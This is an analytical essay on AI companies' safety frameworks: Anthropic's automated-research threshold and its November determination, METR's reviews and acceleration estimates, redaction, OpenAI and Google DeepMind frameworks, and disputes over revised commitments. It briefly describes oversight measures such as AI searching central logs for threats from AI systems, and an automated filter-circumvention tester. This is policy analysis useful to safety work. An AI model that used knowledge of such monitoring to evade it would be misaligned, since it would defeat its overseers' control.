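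METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people's estimates in such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. An updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* anticipates corrections that Anthropic planned to make.

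By August, Anthropic's second risk report had estimated that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that compares the company's documents. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk at "low", but with less confidence, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. In Anthropic's example, that would be a gain of about 76 times in a year instead of 81, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Most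 of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

The answer depends partly on what caused an earlier speed-up in 2025. Suppose, with invented figures, that abilities improved by 10 points a year until 2024, by 15 in 2025 and by 28 now. If AI played no part in the 2025 speed-up, the baseline is 15 and progress is now about 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused it, the baseline is 10 and progress is 2.8 times as fast. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it also believed that AI was a key reason the faster trend continued.

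A broader study that METR published on the same day put the current pace at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this figure and METR's view that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, which bears on the threshold's third condition. In Anthropic's example, a range of 1.3 to 3 means yearly gains of between about 17 and 729 times, so nobody can say with confidence whether the true gain is above or below 81 times.

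Ajeya Cotra was less hesitant in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). From her reading of the study and of Anthropic's policy, it seemed to her that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because much of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Under the stricter terms of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed publication,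 but it redacted nothing. A right to redact is a reasonable protection for trade secrets, but when a company redacts most of the key evidence, readers have to rely on the reviewer's judgement instead of the company's.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an unusual place, the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Zinner traces the wording through three versions:

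| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | In its first filing, Anthropic warns that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its two studies |
| 9 November | The report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, states that Anthropic doesn't think the model has met the threshold, but is uncertain |
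| 10 November | In a second amendment, Anthropic says it has determined that it has met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible because Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this, since it covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. The expectation serves as an alert level here. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind that progress is months old, so a company that waited for the benchmark would respond late.

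But a forecast is hard to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the forecasts but could not publish them. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The policy calls for several measures when a model meets the threshold, and Anthropic had started on some of them early. By April it had launched its research projects on security. On 6 October it finished an automated system for finding ways past its own filters, almost three months ahead of its target, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The system had to match or beat all the participants in the company's reward programme combined. Other measures include keeping central logs of all critical development work, having AI search those logs for threats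 from people or AI systems, and systematically assessing its models' behaviour.

It is unclear whether outside review is mandatory yet. The policy requires a full external review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold because of what it expects, but no existing model has crossed it, the company could argue that the rule doesn't yet apply to any model. That would be an odd reading, since Anthropic also plans external review of reports on the threshold. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

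On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This went beyond the policy's planned measures for this threshold. But most of the danger from automated research arises inside the company, where staff use the models to build better ones, and a pause in general release doesn't by itself slow that work.

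Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's thinking in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it enough to manage the risks. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would set speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Such limits would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would answer the objection that led Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December, three weeks after announcing that it had met the threshold, so the threshold had not changed.

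### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first important case resembled Anthropic's with Claude Opus 4. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and released it with extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. *AI and Biological Risk*, a post on a forecasting blog, rates OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological tests as the most thorough that companies have published.

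In cybersecurity, OpenAI restricted Astra and paused some work on it before it had proof that the model was Critical. Sceptics of voluntary commitments might have expected less. But the company had not finished the planned revision of its framework, so it had to decide much of what counted as adequate safeguards when the model already existed and a release was in prospect, which is what writing criteria in advance is supposed to prevent.

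OpenAI had changed the framework in April 2025. The 2023 draft had four risk levels, and the new version kept only High and Critical. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework's categories of severe risk and left it to other policies.

The same version introduced a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

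OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival has done something specific, and it limits how far OpenAI may go. Anthropic removed its pause commitment before any such event had occurred. OpenAI's condition is the better protection on paper, though OpenAI itself decides whether a rival has met it.

In 2025, two Google DeepMind models reached the company's early-warning alert thresholds, Gemini 2.5 Pro for cyberattacks and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for chemical and biological weapons. The company did not conclude that either model had reached the critical level, but it took precautions with Deep Think because it could not be sure how far below that level the model was.

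Google DeepMind made its threshold for automated research vaguer by dropping the example of a doubled pace, but it made its framework stricter by adding tracked levels in April 2026. Reaching an alert threshold tests a framework less severely than reaching a critical level, since the company may respond by changing the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's record is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave when a safeguard was burdensome.

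### Which of Anthropic's revisions tightened or loosened the policy

Half of Anthropic's eight revisions contain changes of more than one kind, so a single verdict on each version would be misleading.

| Version | Tightened | Loosened | Clarified or reorganised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A new threshold for AI research; more internal criticism and outside advice | Replication became a checkpoint; testing every six months instead of three; no fixed tests or buffer | Safeguards described by their results |
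| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public goals | No commitment to pause regardless of rivals | Company plans separated from advice to the industry |
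| 3.1, April 2026 | – | – | Doubling means progress, not productivity; the company may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | – | – |
| 3.3, May 2026 | – | – | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons revised to fit the threat better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The company must disclose that it has made redactions | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular staff | Steady progress does not meet the research threshold |

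Some of these entries are debatable. The clarifications of April and July narrowed the research threshold in practice, and someone who had read the old wording more broadly could call them a loosening. Restricting unredacted reports to 200 employees may be necessary to protect secrets in a growing company, but it leaves fewer people able to object.

The additions in the table mostly concern what Anthropic must report and who may review it, while the deletions mostly concern what it must do or have ready before it can go ahead.

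### The dispute over broken commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the 2026 rewrite on the day it appeared. He had earlier written the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments, which held that a developer without adequate safeguards should not deploy a dangerous model or even keep it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, Karnofsky (2026) expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thought people had too easily got the impression that the company was making commitments it could not later change.

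He is right that Anthropic broke no rule by changing the policy through its own procedure, but people may have had reason to rely on it. In 2024 the company described version 2.0 as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Someone who read that sentence but not the passages about competitors would have expected more than a plan that could change before it was tested.

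GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If a law requires companies to follow their published frameworks, dropping a promise from a framework also removes a legal duty.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it technically isn't. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because otherwise the commitment adds nothing to the company's judgement at the time.

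The record fits both halves of his prediction to some degree. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent got stronger safeguards without proof that they needed them. Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint after deciding that the ability was less dangerous than it had thought, and it dropped the threshold for entry-level research when it was becoming hard to rule out that models had reached it. Anthropic did not find that a model had crossed either threshold, so these two cases show it changing thresholds in advance rather than explaining away a crossing.

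Anthropic's determination in November is evidence against the charge. The company could have kept arguing that the threshold had not been met because 1.97 is less than two. Instead it declared the threshold met, based on forecasts that few outsiders had seen, while it was trying to sell shares.

Since February, though, a crossing no longer obliges the company to stop if its safeguards are not ready, so acknowledging one had less serious consequences than before. Strict consequences give a company a reason to find that its model is just below the threshold, while mild ones make it easier to be candid. One determination isn't enough to show which of these effects occurred. A company that wanted both candour and a firm consequence could let an outside evaluator with full access decide whether its model has crossed the threshold.
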